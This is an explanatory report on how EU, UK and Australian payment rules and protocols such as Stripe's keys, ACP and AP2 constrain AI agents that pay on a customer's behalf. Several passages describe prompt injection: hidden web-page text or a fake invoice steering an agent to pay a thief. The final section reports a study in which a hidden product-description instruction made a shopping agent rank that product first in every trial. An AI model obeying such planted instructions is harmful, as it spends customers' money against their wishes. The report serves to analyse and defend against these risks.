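A customer owes a plumber €240 and pays through an invoicing app with a payment initiation licence:

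1. She tells the app to pay €240 to the plumber's account. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and she may give that consent through the initiator (Article 64).
2. The app identifies itself to her bank and sends the order. It may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment (Article 66).
3. The bank requires strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity. They must come from different categories: something only she knows, such as a password; something only she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint (Articles 4 and 97).
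4. The bank shows her the amount and the payee, and she approves with her phone and fingerprint. This produces a code that is valid only for €240 to that plumber. Tying the code to one amount and one payee is called dynamic linking (Article 97).
5. The bank checks the code against the order, debits her account and sends the money.

If someone changes the amount to €2,400 or changes the account number after she approves the order, the code no longer matches and the bank should reject the payment. A thief who copied the code could use it only to pay the plumber, whereas a stolen bearer token works for any payment within its scope.

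Dynamic linking does not help if the order was wrong before she approved it. A fraudster may have emailed her a copy of the plumber's invoice with a different account number. She approves, the code is tied to the fraudster's account, and every check succeeds. An app that misreads the invoice can cause the same problem without any fraud. She might notice €420 instead of €240, but few people know their plumber's account number. If she supplied the wrong number and the bank paid that account, the payment legally counts as correctly executed, and the bank need only make reasonable efforts to recover the money (Article 88).

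### Who pays when a customer disputes a payment

Suppose the customer finds a €2,400 payment that she says she never authorised, and the bank's records show that it came through the invoicing app. She reports it to the bank and does not have to work out whether the app or the bank made the mistake. The bank must refund her by the end of the next business day (Article 73). It may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority in writing.

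The bank can then try to recover the money from the app's company. The company must prove that, within its part of the process, the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault affected it (Articles 72 and 73). If the company is liable, it must compensate the bank immediately. If the fault was in the bank's systems, the bank bears the loss. Article 92 also gives a right to compensation when another payment provider caused the loss by failing to use strong authentication.

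Under Article 72, a record that someone used a customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, so it may not be enough to defeat her claim.

The customer bears some or all of the loss in a few situations:

| Situation | What the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| She could not have noticed the theft or misuse before the payment | Nothing |
| A thief used a card or credentials she could have known were missing | Up to €50 |
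| Her bank did not require strong authentication | Nothing, unless she acted fraudulently |
| She had already reported the theft | Nothing, unless she acted fraudulently |
| She broke her security duties intentionally or through gross negligence | Everything |
| She waited more than 13 months to report the payment | Everything, if the bank had given her the required information |
| She approved the payment herself | Everything, under these rules |

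Most of these rules are in Article 74, and the 13-month limit is in Article 71. Article 73 covers only unauthorised payments, so someone tricked by a fraudster into approving a payment gets no refund under it.

Refunding the customer first burdens the bank, which has to advance money for a mistake by a company it did not choose and may have no contract with. The initiator's compulsory insurance is meant to offset this burden by covering its liabilities under Articles 73, 90 and 92. The bank could still lose money if the cover is too small. But the customer gets her refund either way, and the initiator cannot reduce its debt to the bank with a clause in the customer's contract like the one in Doctronic's terms.

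Most of these rules do not apply to companies that only read accounts. If a budgeting app leaks a customer's transactions, a refund cannot restore her privacy, so she has to claim compensation another way.

### What the UK fraud figures show

The UK kept rules based on PSD2 after it left the EU, and customers there now make about 30 million open banking payments a month. *Financial Crime within Open Banking Journeys* (Delesalle, Davey and Joachim, 2025), a report from the body that runs the UK standard, uses data from nine bank brands that handle over 60% of these payments. In the first half of 2025, about 130 in every million open banking payments were fraudulent, compared with an industry average of 450.

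Most of that difference comes from card fraud, because the industry average combines bank transfers with online card purchases. When Delesalle and colleagues split fraud by type, they still divided each count by the total for transfers and card payments together, which makes scams on ordinary transfers look rarer than they are. Dividing the same counts by the relevant kind of payment gives a fairer comparison:

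| Frauds per million payments, January–June 2025 | Open banking | Faster Payments, the main UK transfer system | Online card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster tricked the customer into paying | About 90 | 93 | – |
| Someone else made the payment | About 30 | 18 | 843 |

On these figures, open banking is far safer than paying by card online, but no safer than an ordinary bank transfer. This roughly matches what banks told Delesalle and colleagues. Most of the banks saw no significant difference between open banking fraud and fraud through other channels. The comparison is imperfect because the nine brands volunteered their data and not every institution reports its fraud to the industry body. The payment totals cover all institutions, so the true fraud rate for ordinary transfers may be higher.

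The system seems better at stopping thieves than scams. In 74% of the open banking frauds, fraudsters tricked the customer into paying. Strong authentication worked as intended in those cases, because the customer approved the payment. Between May and September 2025, total fraud rose from 100 to 230 per million payments, mainly because of scams, while unauthorised fraud stayed about the same. Delesalle and colleagues suspected that scams were rising across the payments industry, but had no industry data for those months.

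The data cannot separate the effects of licensing, strong authentication and dynamic linking on fraud, because all three apply to these payments. Payments under a standing permission, where one approval covers many payments, had a lower fraud rate than single payments (40 per million against 140), but people may use standing permissions for safer purposes. The figures are also of little use for judging AI agents, because they count only fraud and would leave out an agent's mistakes, such as paying the wrong plumber.

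### Can an AI agent pass the bank's checks?

Strong authentication relies on a person entering a PIN, giving a fingerprint or responding to a message on a phone. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that an agent cannot do these things in the usual sense, and that no current UK or EU rule explicitly covers authentication by anything other than a human.

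In practice, an agent might still pass the bank's checks. If it runs on a computer where it can see the customer's saved password and text messages, it can enter both the password and the bank's one-time code. But Article 4 requires the two proofs to be independent, and they no longer would be, because anyone who hijacked the agent would have both.

The customer would also be taking a legal risk. Article 69 requires her to take all reasonable steps to keep her credentials safe. If a court decided that giving them to an agent was gross negligence, she could bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment.

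The safest arrangement under the current rules is for the agent to prepare the payment and the customer to approve it on her phone. Dynamic linking stops the agent from changing the payment after she has seen it. But she still has to spot a payment that is already wrong, perhaps because the agent read a fake invoice or followed hidden instructions on a web page. As with consent screens, she will probably stop reading the requests if there are thirty a day. PSD2 lets regulators exempt some payments from strong authentication based on their risk, size or frequency (Article 98). This could reduce approvals but would also remove a check.

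Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, to show that the customer has already authenticated herself. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to a specific amount and payee, when the customer does not yet know one or the other. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on a discussion held in June, describes an agent that may spend up to £200 but finds the right product for £202. The customer might gladly pay the extra £2, but the agent has no authority to spend it. Even if the product cost £198, no code tied to that price would have existed when she gave the instruction.

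### Who needs the licence?

An AI agent cannot hold a payment licence, because PSD2 grants authorisation only to a legal person established in the EU (Article 11). Participants in the roundtable thought that choosing a product for a customer is generally not a regulated activity, but that initiating the payment is. According to Clifford Chance, the company operating an agent that initiates payments must therefore have a licence or work through a licensed company.

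This seems right for a company that offers payments by an agent as a service. Such a company could not easily avoid the requirement by calling itself a software supplier, because PSD2 excludes payment initiation from its exemption for technical services (Article 3). The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text for PSD2's replacement, repeats this exclusion.

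Many operators will probably send payments through a licensed initiator instead of becoming one. The initiator's licence covers how the order is sent, but the agent's choice may have harmed the customer. If an assistant books a flight for the wrong week and the customer approves the payment without noticing, the initiator can prove that its part of the process worked. Because she authorised the payment, PSD2 gives her no refund. She would have to claim against the assistant's maker under its contract or general consumer law.

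The rules are less clear when a customer runs a free, open-source agent on her own laptop. PSD2 regulates payment services provided as a business, and in this case there may be no business to license. The bank may see only what looks like the customer logging in, and FDX reported that some banks were struggling to identify this kind of traffic.

A company with a shopping agent might also try to use the exclusion for commercial agents. PSD2 does not apply to payments made through an agent authorised by agreement to negotiate or conclude purchases for only the buyer or only the seller (Article 3). Lawmakers had human intermediaries in mind, but an AI shopping company that works only for buyers could argue that it qualifies. In its text, the Council of the European Union notes that countries have applied the exclusion very differently and asks the European Banking Authority for guidelines.

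A licence also does not settle whether the agent's decision binds the customer. Some roundtable participants were concerned that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Others thought existing rules were adequate when a consumer had set clear limits in advance. The disagreement matters most for vague instructions, such as "find me the best price", because it is hard to say what the customer consented to.

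### The new EU regulation is not yet law

PSD2 still applied in early December 2026. Its replacement consists of a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which covers how companies treat customers and who bears losses, and a third directive, PSD3, which covers licensing. Negotiators agreed on both in November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

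The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to hold its second reading, and signature and publication had to follow (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), although some coverage, including Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, described the Council's vote as formal adoption of the package. The committee's chair has said she would recommend accepting the text without amendments, so it will probably not change much.

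Companies will then have a long time to prepare, because the main rules are unlikely to apply before the middle of 2028 on either reported timetable. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* puts the start at 21 months after entry into force for most of the April text, and 27 months for the rules on verifying payees.

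The regulation keeps payment initiation and account information as distinct services, but changes who bears some losses:

- If a fraudster initiates or changes a payment, the law will treat it as unauthorised and make the provider liable, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*.
- A customer who pays a fraudster posing as her payment provider can get a full refund if she reports the fraud to the police and the provider, as PYMNTS reported.
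- Providers must monitor transactions, in real time for instant transfers, and Mondaq notes that failing to do so can affect who gets a refund.
- Providers must offer spending limits, compare the payee's name with the account number, and use strong authentication in more situations, according to Mondaq's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*.
- A technical company that fails to support strong authentication can be liable for the direct loss, up to the amount of the payment, under the Council of the European Union's text.

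The rule on payments that a fraudster initiates might help victims of prompt injection. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent pay a thief, the customer could argue that the thief initiated the payment. Her argument would be weaker if she had approved the payment on her phone, because her case would look like an ordinary scam. The rule would not cover an agent's mistake if no fraudster was involved.

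The monitoring duty may make it harder for agents to make payments. Freshfields explains that many fraud systems flag accounts that send several payment requests in quick succession. An agent may do this for good reasons, but a bank that could owe refunds for poor monitoring has a strong incentive to block such payments. Participants in the roundtable knew of no satisfactory way to tell legitimate agents from suspicious automated activity.

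### What the UK regulator has said

In June 2026, payments lawyers and companies were still waiting for guidance on agent payments from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment companies in the UK. Clifford Chance records that the Treasury had signalled that its forthcoming payments rules would address agent payments. In the meantime, companies can use the FCA's live testing programme to try new services with real customers and payments. Participants also thought the existing licence for payment initiators could be adapted to agents.

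The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, but Freshfields finds it unclear whether this obliges a bank to accept payments from its customers' agents. The Duty could also justify restricting agents that expose customers to too much risk. In October 2024, the FCA told chief executives that inadequate scam detection was a foreseeable harm under the Duty. Freshfields thinks the regulator may take the same view of companies that fail to adapt their fraud controls to agents.

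For fraud involving agents, Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the UK's scheme for victims of payment scams. Under that scheme, the customer's provider usually has to reimburse her, up to £85,000, and the provider that received the money pays half. This would suit a case in which a criminal hijacks an agent, because the receiving provider had the criminal as a customer and might have stopped the fraud. But if an agent buys an £800 flight for the wrong week, the scheme would not fit, since the airline's bank did nothing wrong and the airline may have supplied the flight it sold.

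## Standing permissions with limits in the UK and Australia

UK bank customers can already approve payments before anyone knows the exact amounts. With a variable recurring payment, the customer authenticates once with her bank and sets limits, and a licensed payment initiator can then send payments within those limits without asking her again. This standing permission would suit many AI agents better than a request on the customer's phone for every payment. Australia passed a law in 2024 that covers payments and also other acts, such as switching energy provider or changing an address. A change of address involves no sum of money, so it needs another kind of limit.

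### What the customer agrees to

An ordinary OAuth scope is too crude to express a spending limit. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*, part of the UK technical standard, notes that there is no standard way to write a scope for, say, a certain amount on a certain date. The initiator's access token therefore has only the general scope `payments`, and the bank keeps the limits in a separate consent record. The customer sets one up like this:

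1. She agrees the limits with the initiator, which may suggest figures but must let her change them.
2. The initiator registers the consent with her bank.
3. The bank authenticates her and shows her the terms. At this point she can only accept or reject the whole consent.
4. The initiator receives a token that lasts as long as the consent, and quotes the consent's identifier with every payment.

The main fields come from Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents*:

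| Field | Is it compulsory? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | Yes, for transfers between a customer's own accounts | The initiator must repeat it unchanged in every payment; the bank normally relies on it to skip strong authentication |
| Maximum per payment | Yes | The initiator must not request more, and the bank must refuse if it does |
| Maximum per period, from a day to a year | Yes, at least one | The same |
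| Expiry date | No; if it is blank, the consent has no end | The same; the initiator also loses access to the account |

The bank's check matters most for AI agents, because it is a firm limit outside the model, as David C recommends.

### A £500 monthly limit at work

Suppose a customer sets limits of £200 a payment and £500 a month, and the initiator has already spent £350 this month. The bank would treat its next request as follows:

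| Next request | Within £200? | Month's total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £140 | Yes | £490 | Paid |
| £180 | Yes | £530 | Refused |
| £220 | No | £570 | Refused |

Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRPS* requires the bank, when it refuses a payment over a limit, to return an error that names the limit. Without that information, an agent might keep sending the same request, as one model did when MedGuard hid the reason for an error. An agent that knows the monthly limit is the problem can wait for the next month or ask the customer to approve a single payment.

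A £200 limit on each payment would not stop an agent from paying £600 in three instalments, but the monthly limit would. If the monthly limit follows the calendar, however, an agent could spend £500 on 31 March and another £500 on 1 April. A consent can contain up to six limits for different periods, so the customer could add a weekly limit of £250, which would cap spending over the two days at £250 if they fell in the same week.

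Spending is also counted separately for each consent. According to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, a customer can give any number of consents, even for the same payee. Someone who lets three assistants each spend up to £500 a month has agreed to up to £1,500 a month, perhaps without adding it up. Refunds don't restore the allowance, so the bank may refuse a customer's next legitimate payment even if she has just had £140 refunded.

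The most a customer can lose depends on how long a problem goes unnoticed. At £500 a month, an unwanted series of payments could cost £6,000 in a year. An expiry date would reduce the possible loss, but the standard doesn't require one, and the bank isn't allowed to cut off an initiator just because the consent has long gone unused. The initiator is supposed to manage forgotten consents, although it has less to lose from them than the customer does.

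### Why transfers between a customer's own accounts came first

Britain's competition authority ordered nine banks to support these payments for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. It acted more to promote competition than to improve safety. According to the FAQs, it wanted customers to earn more interest on spare cash and to have alternatives to overdrafts. For instance, an app can move £300 into a savings account after payday, or draw on a cheaper loan before the current account is overdrawn.

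Sweeping is also a fairly safe place to start, because a mistake usually leaves the money in the customer's own accounts. If the app moves her rent money into savings, the rent payment may bounce and she may owe a late fee, but she can move the money back. To keep mistakes reversible, the rules exclude purchases and any savings account that automatically passes the money on to investments. However, the initiator must check that both accounts belong to the same person, so the safeguard depends on the company that wants to make the transfer.

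Sweeping may also explain why Delesalle and colleagues found less fraud under standing permissions. The FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025) attributes much of the growth in payments under these permissions to sweeping.

### Paying other people

Banks do not have to offer variable recurring payments to businesses, so the industry has had to agree on terms. By December 2025, variable recurring payments of all kinds made up 16% of open banking payments. By then, 31 firms had set up the UK Payments Initiative to run a commercial scheme, which launched on 2 June 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *UK Payments Initiative UK banks and fintechs launch new payment scheme*, 2026). The first permitted payees are government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services firms (A&O Shearman, *UKPI launches new payments scheme*).

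An agent could therefore pay an electricity bill through the scheme, but it could not buy groceries. Starting with such payees makes sense, because a thief would struggle to pose as a licensed water company. Open Banking Limited's *MLA Schedules* (2025), an early draft of the commercial terms, excluded retail-style purchases even when the seller was a public body or charity. The FCA wants the payments to extend to online shopping eventually, and UK Finance's *Industry Proposal for a Commercial Model for Wave 2 cVRP* (2026) covers fees and purchase protection for the next stage.

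The scheme was still at an early stage in October, when Chris Corbett of Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, told a conference that making it succeed would be a good test of the UK's wider payments plans. Emily Rayment of Open Banking Limited saw potential in agent payments but said somebody would first have to deal with consent and liability (Open Banking Expo's *Open Banking payments face reliability and data barriers, industry warns* (2026)). The regulator planned to consult on long-term rules by the end of 2026, once it had the legal powers (FCA's *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*).

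A shopping agent would need a looser consent than an agent that pays bills, because the customer does not know in advance which shop it will choose. The technical standard allows the consent to leave the payee blank until each payment, and even to leave out the limits, if the bank and the initiator have a suitable contract. If an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page, a fixed payee means it can at worst overpay the electricity company, which can return the money. If the payee were blank, the agent could send a thief £500 in an afternoon under the limits in the example. For an agent that reads untrusted material, the fixed payee may protect the customer more than either limit on the amount.

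### Disputes and losses

According to Open Banking Limited's *Good Practice* (2023), which covers sweeping, a payment outside the limits is unauthorised, so the customer gets the same refund from her bank as under PSD2. If she entered the wrong account when she set up the transfers, she will probably have to claim from the initiator instead of the bank.

A payment within the limits normally counts as authorised, even if the customer didn't want it. If an agent pays £140 for a £40 bill, she would usually have to ask the payee for the other £100. But the guidance makes an exception for limits that were too broad when they were set. Suppose an initiator sets a limit of £5,000 a payment for a customer whose bills never exceed £80, and then takes £3,000. She could argue that she never gave clear, specific and informed consent to such a payment. If she won, the bank would refund her and the initiator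 would have to compensate the bank.

This gives initiators a financial reason to follow least privilege, because they may have to cover the loss if they set careless limits. A developer who requests a broad OAuth scope usually pays nothing for it. But nobody has defined how narrow the limits must be. A limit of £100 a month is easy to justify for a phone bill, but an assistant that handles all of a household's bills might need £1,500 in January and £600 in June. The customer could reasonably argue either way about whether a £1,500 limit was too broad.

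Open Banking Limited's *cVRP Rulebook* (2025), a draft of the commercial rules that may change, requires initiators to set limits proportionate to the expected size and frequency of payments. It also requires at least 48 hours' notice before a regular payment that varies in amount or timing, so that the customer can cancel it. The notice would give her time to catch an agent's mistake only if she reads it herself, and an agent that sorts her email might file it away first. The draft also waives the notice if she is present or consents at the time of the payment, and it is unclear whether an agent could be present on her behalf.

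When two companies dispute who should bear a loss, the draft schedules give the company facing the claim five business days to accept or reject liability, and another five to pay if it accepts. If they still disagree, the scheme's operator can decide.

The customer can cancel the consent through the initiator or her bank, though a payment already in progress may still go through. Cancelling does not reverse earlier payments, as the initiator Yapily tells customers in *Recurring Payments* (2026). She can take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

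### Australia's law on actions

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets customers of banks and energy companies share their data with accredited companies. The Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Act 2024 allows the government to extend the scheme from reading data to "action initiation", in which an accredited company sends instructions on the customer's behalf. These could include requests to make a payment, open or close an account, switch provider or update personal details.

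The Act separates passing on an instruction from carrying it out. Suppose a customer asks an app to give her bank a new address. The app's company sends the instruction, and the bank changes its own record. Each has its own duties:

| | Company that passes on the instruction | Company that carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Needs accreditation | Must take part if the government includes it |
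| Main duty | Send only what the customer has validly requested, and act efficiently, honestly and fairly | Carry out the instruction if it would ordinarily do so for a customer |
| Law that governs its part | The Consumer Data Right | Mostly the law that already applied to the action |

A bank that lets customers change their address online could not refuse the same change just because it came through an accredited company. The bank could presumably still ask for proof of the new address if it normally does so. This approach is closer to PSD2 than to the American rules on health records.

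The separation should also help locate a mistake, since either the app sent the wrong address or the bank entered it wrongly. Who compensates the customer still depends largely on the existing law for each kind of action.

Before a type of action becomes available under the Act, a minister must declare it and say which companies must accept it, and detailed rules and technical standards must then be written. No minister had declared one by mid-2025, and by then the government had other priorities for the scheme. In August 2024, the month Parliament passed the Act, the government announced a "reset" because few customers were sharing their data and companies were complaining about the cost.

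American health officials also chose to get read access working first. There is a case, however, for introducing write access first. Customers may not bother to share their data partly because sharing it achieves so little on its own. An app that finds a cheaper electricity tariff still leaves the customer to fill in the forms, and a service that could also switch her to the new tariff might attract many more people.

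### Limits where there is no amount

A monthly limit works for payments because losses can be added together and any pound can replace another. The bank can compare the month's total with a £500 limit, and a customer who loses £140 can get £140 back. But one wrong address might only delay a catalogue, while another might send a replacement bank card to a thief. Limiting an agent to one address change a year would not help much, since the first change could be the harmful one.

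The payee field is a better model than the amounts. A customer who is moving house could approve one new address in advance and let an agent pass it on to her bank, her energy company and her dentist. Whatever the agent read along the way, it could not substitute another address. Utah uses a similar limit when it lets Doctronic's AI renew a drug only at the dose a doctor last chose. The other parts of a UK consent have rough equivalents too:

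| Limit on payments | Possible limit on a change of address |
|---|---|
| Fixed payee | One new address, which the customer approved |
| Maximum per payment | Permission to change the postal address, but not the phone number that receives security codes |
| Maximum per month | One change at each company |
| Expiry date | 30 days after the move |

Even so, the customer could approve the wrong address, or a thief could approve one in her name. The company that holds the record can reduce the damage by limiting how a new address can be used. A bank might write to the old address and wait ten days before sending a card to the new one. The delay would annoy a customer who has just moved and lost her card, but the bank could let her collect a replacement from a branch. The bank should also keep the old address on file so that staff can restore it quickly.

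Switching energy provider is somewhere in between, because it involves numbers. A customer could let an agent switch her only if she would save at least $150 a year, pay no exit fee and sign up for no more than 12 months. The exit fee and contract length are easy to check, but the saving is harder because it depends on two companies' prices and on how much electricity she will use next year. A UK bank can check a £180 request against its own records, but neither energy company has all the information needed to check the saving, so the customer would probably have to rely on the agent's calculation. The agent could also meet all three conditions and still lose her a discount for running medical equipment at home, because she hadn't thought to mention it.

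## Payment tokens and signed mandates for AI agents

A customer who sends an agent shopping cares about more than the price. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published several protocols that express some of her conditions in a form that a shop or payment company can check. These protocols build on ordinary payment APIs, which already address the simpler risks of keys that grant too many permissions and requests that are processed twice.

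### Restricted keys and repeated requests

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, gives each business a secret key. A program with this key can do almost anything in the account, including charging customers, issuing refunds and reading customers' details. The business can also create restricted keys, each with no access, read access or write access to each kind of resource, such as refunds or customers.

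An agent that answers questions about late refunds can be given read-only access to them. If a customer's message tricks it into trying to issue a $500 refund, Stripe rejects the request. An agent that issues refunds needs write access, which allows a $2,000 refund as well as a $20 one. The business has to enforce any limit on the amount in its own code, between the agent and Stripe.

An idempotency key is a unique label that a program attaches to a request so that repeating the request doesn't repeat its effect. Suppose a program charges a customer $118 through Stripe, and the connection drops before the response arrives. If the program resends the request with the same label, Stripe returns the first result instead of charging her twice. This is simpler than MedGuard's method of comparing the record before and after a write.

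The protection works only if the label stays the same. An agent that loses track of what it has done may decide that the order is unpaid and start again with a new label, which Stripe would treat as a new purchase. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore create the label, for instance from the order number. Stripe may also discard labels after 24 hours, so they may not stop an agent from paying the same bill again a week later.

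### A token for one purchase

A customer's agent needs a way to pay shops it has never dealt with, preferably without holding her card number. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard for this, ACP, which Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. The agent opens a checkout with the shop, and the shop receives a payment token instead of the card details. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the token is limited by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. The shop's system still holds the authoritative record of what is in the basket.

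Suppose the token allows one shoe shop to take up to $118 for one checkout within the next hour. A thief who copies the token cannot spend it elsewhere, and the shop cannot use it to take $180. But these limits don't specify which shoes to buy, so the token works equally well for size 8 and size 9.

### How card networks identify agents

Shops also need to distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's script, much as banks do when agents log in as customers. The two largest card networks approach this differently:

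- Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a published key.
- Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues card tokens tied to a particular agent, which lets the customer's bank recognise that an agent is paying.

Knowing which agent is calling helps a shop block impostors and complain to the right company. It is less useful against prompt injection, because an agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page still has its genuine key.

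### What each party signs in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to limit an agent even if nobody trusts it. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's designers left identifying agents to other protocols and concentrated on mandates. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user authorised.

When Google published AP2 in September 2025, the protocol had an Intent Mandate for the user's instructions, a Cart Mandate for a finished basket and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, keeps only the last of these names. It has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how she pays. Each can be "open", with conditions that a later purchase must meet, or "closed", for one specific purchase. An open Checkout Mandate does roughly the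 job of the old Intent Mandate, and a closed one replaces the Cart Mandate.

If the user is present, a card purchase goes like this:

1. Her agent assembles a basket with the shop, and the shop signs a record of the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that basket.
3. She reads them on an approval screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model, and signs both, for example with her fingerprint.
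4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks it, possibly with the card network, and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the basket is the one it signed.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token is for this basket and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

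Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the shop's signed basket. If someone changes an item or a price, the code no longer matches. This is similar to dynamic linking in European banking, but it ties her approval to the contents of the basket as well as the amount and payee.

The card network can see the Payment Mandate, which shows the shop, the amount and the card, but only the hash of the items. The network could still try to guess the basket by hashing likely purchases and comparing the results, so AP2 requires some randomness in the data behind the hash. Its specification prohibits a common type of signature that has no randomness of its own, but its security guidance allows that type if the shop adds random data to the basket. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping standard, points out this conflict.

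### When the user is absent

When a user wants an agent to buy something later, there is no basket for her to sign yet, so she signs open mandates that set her conditions. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies receive both kinds and check the purchase against her conditions.

| | User present | User absent | Who checks it |
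|---|---|---|---|
| Basket and total | Shop signs | Shop signs | Shop, against the mandate |
| Open mandates | Not needed | User signs | Shop and payment companies |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | User signs | Agent signs | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User signs | Agent signs | Wallet, payment processor and possibly the card network |

Each open mandate names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without that key. Splitting the authorization into two mandates also protects the user's bargaining position, because the wallet can check her maximum price without the shop having to know it. If the user has approved three shops, the agent can show each one its own name on the list and hide the other two.

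AP2 allows either the user or the company that provides her agent to sign the mandate. The user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. If the company signs instead, it shows her the approval screen and then uses its own key, so the signature proves only that the company recorded an approval. If she later says she never approved anything, the main evidence against her comes from a company that may have an interest in the outcome.

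### Shoes in size 9, up to $120, by Friday

Suppose a customer asks her agent for a particular running shoe in size 9, for up to $120, by Friday. The agent has to turn her request into conditions for the open mandates, which she approves before she goes out.

The price limit is easy to enforce because AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a field for the maximum amount. If the agent later assembles a basket for $131, the wallet refuses to pay. The limit applies to the whole payment, so a $115 pair of shoes with $7 delivery would also fail, even if she meant the limit to cover only the shoes.

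The size is harder to enforce, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of condition, permitted merchants and permitted items. The first version of AP2 let the agent restate the user's request in ordinary language. If "size 9" appeared only in that restatement, a $118 basket in size 8 would pass, because the code that checks a basket compares amounts and product codes and does not interpret sentences.

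In the current version, the product code can include the size, as in the specification's example of a trainer whose code ends in `womens_9_0`. If the mandate permits only that code, the shop must refuse an order for the size 8 pair, which has a different code, and must also refuse a basket with an extra pair of socks. But another example identifies a shoe only as "Red Style". If the shop uses one code for every size, the size 8 pair still passes.

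"By Friday" probably means she wants to have the shoes by Friday. AP2 can set an expiry date for the mandate and a latest date for the payment, but it defines no condition for delivery. The agent could meet both deadlines by paying on Friday afternoon for shoes that arrive on Tuesday.

| Basket | Size only in ordinary language | Size in the product code |
|---|---|---|
| $131, size 9, arrives Thursday | Refused | Refused |
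| $118, size 8, arrives Thursday | Accepted | Refused |
| $118, size 9, arrives Tuesday | Accepted | Accepted |
| $118, size 9, arrives Thursday | Accepted | Accepted |

The customer's signature is equally valid in every row of the table. It proves what she authorised, but software can enforce only the terms that someone made explicit. Signed mandates, which AP2's documentation presents as the answer to agents that misunderstand their users, help if she reads the approval screen and spots the mistake. If the agent writes size 8 by mistake and she approves it without noticing, the mandate becomes evidence against her, though who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

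AP2 lets developers define new conditions, so somebody could add one for delivery. A shop that does not recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This is the safe choice, but the shopper could then use the new condition only at shops that support it. Other shops could ask her to come back and approve the basket herself.

Some requests are too vague to express as a list of product codes. AP2's overview gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but somebody has to decide which seats count as close. The shop can insist that the user confirm the purchase if she has not named a specific product. This is sensible, but it means the agent has to wait for her instead of buying the tickets the moment they go on sale.

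Even explicit numeric limits can be set wrongly, because the specification is inconsistent about units. The maximum for a single payment is in cents, so $120 is entered as 12,000, but the specification's short example gives this limit as 100.50. The budget for repeated payments has no stated unit, and its example appears to be in dollars. A developer who enters a $120 budget as 12,000 may therefore authorise the agent to spend $12,000.

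### Two purchases from one approval

Suppose the agent finds the shoes at two shops for $118 each and orders both pairs. Each order meets the customer's conditions, and an idempotency key would not block the second because the orders are different requests to different companies.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the agent mainly responsible for preventing overlapping purchases under the same open mandate. The agent must not sign a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. The document assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which would be the language model. This is presumably a mistake, since AP2 elsewhere suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before the agent signs it. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but are not required to.

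A UK bank, by contrast, adds up the payments under a standing permission and must refuse one that exceeds the limit. AP2 could require the wallet to do something similar for single purchases. The wallet must already keep a running total when a mandate allows repeated payments within a budget, and it would see both orders if they used the same card.

Cancelling a mandate is also less certain than withdrawing a standing permission in the UK, which a customer can do through her bank. AP2 recommends that the agent's app let users manage active mandates, but it does not specify a way to cancel one outside the app. If an attacker controls the agent, the user may have to block the card or wait for the mandate to expire.

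### Attacks before the signature

Several research groups have attacked AP2 by changing what the agent reads before anyone signs anything. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent built on the first version of AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent was asked for basketball shoes, and one product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request, though every signature would still have been valid.

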